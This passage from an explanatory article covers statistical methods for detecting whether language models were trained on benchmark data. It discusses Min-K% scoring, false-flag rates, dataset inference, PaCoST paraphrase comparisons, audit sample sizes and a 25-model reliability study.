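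An even bigger problem is that the scored code appears to be the models' own output. A model usually generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own code will tend to score high whether or not anything similar was in the training data. Scoring line by line adds to the problem, since a line may have only a few tokens and many lines are standard in thousands of programs. The selection is also puzzling, because Baggio and colleagues describe the 81 solutions as correct submissions, but their results imply that at least 11 of the problems were not solved by any model. They caution that the analysis gives an indirect signal, not definitive proof.

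### When most of the flags are wrong

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 leaked into the training data. The auditor's threshold has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about what Min-K% achieved on WikiMIA. It flags 20 of the 100 contaminated items and 45 of the 900 clean ones, so more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. The proportion depends on how much of the benchmark leaked:

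| Contaminated items | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 500 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

A threshold chosen for overall accuracy, like the one in the book audit, wouldn't help. It is suited to cases where both kinds of error are equally bad and half the texts are members. At the rates estimated above, it would flag about 80 of the contaminated items and 180 of the clean ones.

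The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag. On a clean benchmark the auditor would expect 50 flags, give or take about 7, so 65 would be mild evidence that something had leaked. The auditor could even estimate how much:

contaminated share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

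The estimate is accurate only if both rates are. When Duan and colleagues moved a threshold from new Wikipedia articles to older unseen ones, its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 24.3%. If that happened on a clean benchmark, the formula would give a contaminated share of 129%. A smaller error would be harder to notice, because a clean benchmark with an actual false-positive rate of 6.5% would produce the same 65 flags as the example.

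Well-matched unseen items reduce this risk, but the auditor needs a lot of them. Suppose the auditor has 100 and sets the threshold so that five exceed it. By chance alone, the true false-positive rate could easily be from about 2% to 10%. A clean benchmark of 1,000 items would then produce about 20 to 100 flags.

### Dataset inference

A dataset-level test compares a benchmark's average score with the average score of unseen items, so it doesn't need to classify individual items. Random differences between items partly cancel out in an average, so a gap too small to show whether any one item was in the training data may still be clear across a thousand items.

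The best-known test of this kind is dataset inference. Maini and colleagues designed it for disputes over copyright, in which an author suspects that a developer trained a model on a book. The author supplies two sets of text. One is the suspect set, such as passages from the published book. The other is a set of similar passages that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The test then has four steps:

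1. Split each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores, including Min-K%, for every text in the A halves.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores whether a text is suspect (labelled 0) or unseen (labelled 1). The regression gives more weight to the scores that separate the two sets best.
4. Apply the regression to the B halves and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the suspect texts have lower values on average.

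The B halves are essential because a regression on 52 scores will find some combination that separates the A halves even if the model has seen neither set. A combination that fits only chance differences should fail on the new texts in the B halves.

The t-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model hadn't trained on the suspect set. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the results:

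combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

A combined p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, which only just passes, and ten of 0.05 combine to 0.40, which fails.

They tested the method with Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each. It detected the training texts in all 20 cases, often with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two halves of the held-out data, the method gave no false positives.

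This result is striking because Min-K% alone had an AUC close to 0.5 on similar splits. With 1,000 texts in each group, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires a gap of about half a standard deviation, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.64. The 52 scores combined may work much better than any one of them alone. But the training and held-out texts could also differ slightly, and the false-positive check would miss this because it compares held-out texts only with each other.

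Dataset inference needs an unseen set that comes from the same distribution as the suspect set and is private, so that the developer can't have trained on it. Even drafts of a book may not match the published version perfectly, since editing could make the text more predictable. Creators of a new benchmark could write 2,000 questions, publish a random 1,000 and keep the rest for later audits. This isn't possible for an existing benchmark whose questions are all public.

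### PaCoST: pairing each question with a rewording

Zhang, Lin and Wan try to create the missing unseen set. Their test, PaCoST, uses another language model to reword every question in the benchmark. The audited model answers both versions of each question, and after each answer the auditor asks it whether the answer is correct. The probability the model gives to "Yes" is the measure of its confidence. If the model trained on the original questions, it should be more confident in its answers to those than to the rewordings.

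Each question is compared only with its own rewording, so differences in topic and difficulty between questions largely drop out. PaCoST tests whether the average difference in confidence is above zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

For example, if 400 questions have an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 0.02 / (0.2 / √400) = 2.0. The one-sided p-value is about 0.02, below the test's limit of 0.05. The test doesn't use Min-K% scores and needs no threshold for individual items.

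In the experiment with WMDP questions, where Min-K% on whole items had missed nearly all the contamination, PaCoST gave p-values of 0.0002 or less for both fine-tuned models. On questions the models hadn't trained on, the p-values were 0.92 and 0.75. PaCoST still detected the contamination with 100 questions.

Zhang, Lin and Wan then ran PaCoST on ten public models and six benchmarks. Of the 60 tests, 24 gave p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. They suspect contamination in nine of the ten models, but sensitivity to wording might explain some of these results. The clean models in their first experiment showed no such effect, but that experiment used one benchmark. Like other comparisons between wordings, PaCoST would tend to miss a model that had trained on paraphrases.

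### How many items an audit needs

If a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the audit may have been too small. Shihab and colleagues work out how to tell these apart. The power of an audit is its probability of detecting contamination when it is present. Power depends on the number of items, the contaminated fraction and what they call the efficacy of the score. Efficacy is the gap between the average scores of members and non-members, measured in standard deviations of the non-members' scores.

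If a fraction a of the benchmark is contaminated and the efficacy is e, the average score of the benchmark shifts by a × e standard deviations. The random error in an average of m items is 1/√m standard deviations. A test with a 5% false-positive rate requires a shift of 1.645 times this error. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true shift has to be larger by another 0.84 times the error, which makes about 2.486 in total. Setting a × e equal to 2.486/√m and solving for m gives:

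items needed = (2.486 / (a × e))²

By the earlier formula for normally distributed scores, AUC = Φ(e / √2), an AUC of 0.53, about what Min-K% achieved on MMLU questions that the largest Hubble model had seen once, corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.10. Its 0.57 on matched pretraining text from OLMo 2 corresponds to 0.25, and the 0.88 that the better methods averaged on GSM8K corresponds to 1.66. The audits would then need approximately these numbers of items:

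| Contaminated fraction | AUC 0.53 | AUC 0.57 | AUC 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 400 | 9 |
| 10% | 62,000 | 10,000 | 220 |
| 5% | 250,000 | 40,000 | 900 |
| 1% | 6.2 million | 990,000 | 22,000 |

Halving the contaminated fraction quadruples the number of items needed to detect it, and so does halving the efficacy. An auditor can't choose the size of an existing benchmark, so it is often more useful to calculate the smallest contaminated fraction the audit could detect. With all 5,000 problems in the MATH test set, that fraction would be 35% at an AUC of 0.53, 14% at 0.57 and 2% at 0.88.

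These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score of unseen items exactly. In practice the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of n unseen items, so m in the formula becomes 1 / (1/m + 1/n), which can never exceed n, however large the benchmark is. With 250 unseen items, the audit that needed 220 benchmark items would need about 2,100, and the one that needed 10,000 would be impossible. A shortage of matched unseen items can therefore limit an audit as much as a small benchmark does.

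The items must also be independent. Shihab and colleagues count near-duplicates and paraphrases of one source item as a single item. A benchmark with 100 templates and ten versions of each would count as 100 items, not 1,000.

### Small audits need more than the formula says

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on small language models that they had trained further on a random half of a set of news or Wikipedia articles. They ran 12 experiments and kept the nine that passed their checks, which included a blind baseline. For each of these, they used the formula to calculate how many items would give 80% power if 20% of them were contaminated, and the results ranged from 14 to 72.

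The formula recommended too few items in all nine experiments. In eight of them the actual power was between 61% and 74%, and in the ninth it was 1%. Where the number of items needed could be measured, the formula typically recommended about 60% of it. In an earlier set of experiments, adding 40% to the recommended number did not reliably fix the problem.

They think the likely reason is that the formula treats the average score as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation with a few dozen items. The significance test they used was also cautious, and they have not separated the two effects. The large item counts in the table above should be less affected, but the smallest, such as nine items, are not realistic.

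An auditor can choose how many items to test by simulating the audit. The auditor starts with scores from items known to be seen or unseen by the model. For each possible audit size, a program repeatedly draws a mixture with 20% seen items and runs the actual significance test on it. The auditor picks the smallest size at which the test detects contamination at least 80% of the time, after allowing for uncertainty, and confirms it on items that were set aside. If the confirmation fails, the auditor tries 1.5 times the original size, then twice the original size.

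In eight experiments, this procedure recommended 30 to 120 items, with power of 79% to 92%. In the ninth, where the formula's recommendation had led to 1% power, the procedure produced no recommendation. In that experiment, the score that had looked best on the known items didn't work on the rest.

An outside auditor can seldom run this simulation because it requires items known to be in the model's training data, and Shihab and colleagues accept that these are generally unavailable for closed models. The auditor can still assume a range of plausible efficacies and report what fraction the audit could have detected under each.

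Proving how much of a benchmark leaked is harder still. Shihab and colleagues also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the contaminated fraction that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. In their main audits, this limit never rose above zero. They estimate that if 10% of a benchmark leaked, a limit above zero would require 14,000 to 79,000 items in each group.

### Pooled tests on 25 models

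Pooling works well when the unseen items match the benchmark, but auditors usually have to use whatever unseen items are available. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three dataset-level methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including medical and Polish models. Of the 335 audit outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct.

Even this figure is flattering. According to the results in their tables, the model had trained on the text in only 115 of the 335 cases. An auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right 220 times. The tables give this breakdown, with uncertain results counted as wrong:

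| Method | Correct | Real exposures detected | Clean cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 23 of 48 | 82 of 96 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | 1 of 19 | 24 of 28 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 25 of 48 | 46 of 96 |

Dataset inference did best, and on the Pile it was right in 28 of 32 cases. Its false alarms came from badly matched reference sets. For OLMo 2, Zarzecki and colleagues tested a benchmark's training split, using its test split as the reference. The method correctly detected that the models had trained on the GSM8K training split. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for all three model sizes, although the developers hadn't used them. The training and test splits probably differ in difficulty or style, which is another form of distribution shift.

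It also missed about half of the real exposures. It didn't detect the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models. On the Polish models, detection was harder with small datasets, some of which had only about 1,150 examples in each split.

Post-hoc dataset inference creates its own unseen set. A small language model is trained on part of the benchmark and then writes new endings for the remaining texts. The auditor trains one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another that also uses membership scores from the audited model. If the second classifier performs better, this counts as evidence that the audited model was trained on the benchmark.

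With 2,000 texts, the generated endings were so poor that the text-only classifier recognised them with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, and the membership scores could therefore add little. Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test on the Pile with endings from a generator trained on nearly all of the relevant text. The text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct outcomes rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method can work, but few benchmarks are large enough for it.

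CoDeC compares the average log-probability of each item with and without another item from the same benchmark in front of it, so it needs no unseen set. The added item usually makes an unfamiliar item easier to predict but may not help with a memorised one. The contamination score is the share of items that become less likely, and a score above 80% counts as contaminated. On the Pile, CoDeC scored the training and held-out texts almost identically, at 84% or more, so it flagged them all. Zarzecki and colleagues consider it useful for comparing models on the same benchmark, but not for certifying that a benchmark is clean.

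Both forms of dataset inference used four scores: perplexity, the average over the least likely 5% of tokens (Min-K% with k = 5), the average over the most likely 5%, and zlib. The experiment shows that combining Min-K% with other scores doesn't make up for a poor reference set, but it doesn't measure how well Min-K% would do if pooled alone.

Zarzecki and colleagues also ran dataset inference on Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers haven't fully disclosed their training data. The method flagged Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 on the GSM8K training split but not Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on that split. The support for this is weak because the method missed half of the known exposures.

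### What a positive or negative result supports

A positive result from a pooled test is evidence about the benchmark as a whole. If the unseen items come from the same source as the benchmark and a blind baseline can't distinguish the two groups, a significant gap is good evidence that the model trained on at least some of the benchmark or on text very close to it. If the unseen items are newer, easier or differently written, a significant gap shows only that the groups differ. Even with well-matched groups, the test doesn't show which items leaked, how much the leak raised the benchmark score or whether the developer did it on purpose.

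Testing more models also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 clean models at a 5% false-positive rate should expect one false alarm, or two at the 10% level used for dataset inference. Before naming a developer, the auditor should correct for the number of tests and look for separate evidence, such as the model completing benchmark questions word for word.

A negative result is evidence only against contamination that the audit had a good chance of detecting. Suppose an auditor compares 1,000 benchmark questions with 1,000 matched unseen ones, using a score with an AUC of 0.57, and finds no significant gap. By the formula, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a leak of about 44% of the benchmark. It would probably have missed a leak of 10%. The auditor should report the 44% along with the assumed AUC and the kind of exposure that AUC applies to, since a score calibrated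 on exact copies has much less power to detect paraphrases or questions used in reinforcement learning.
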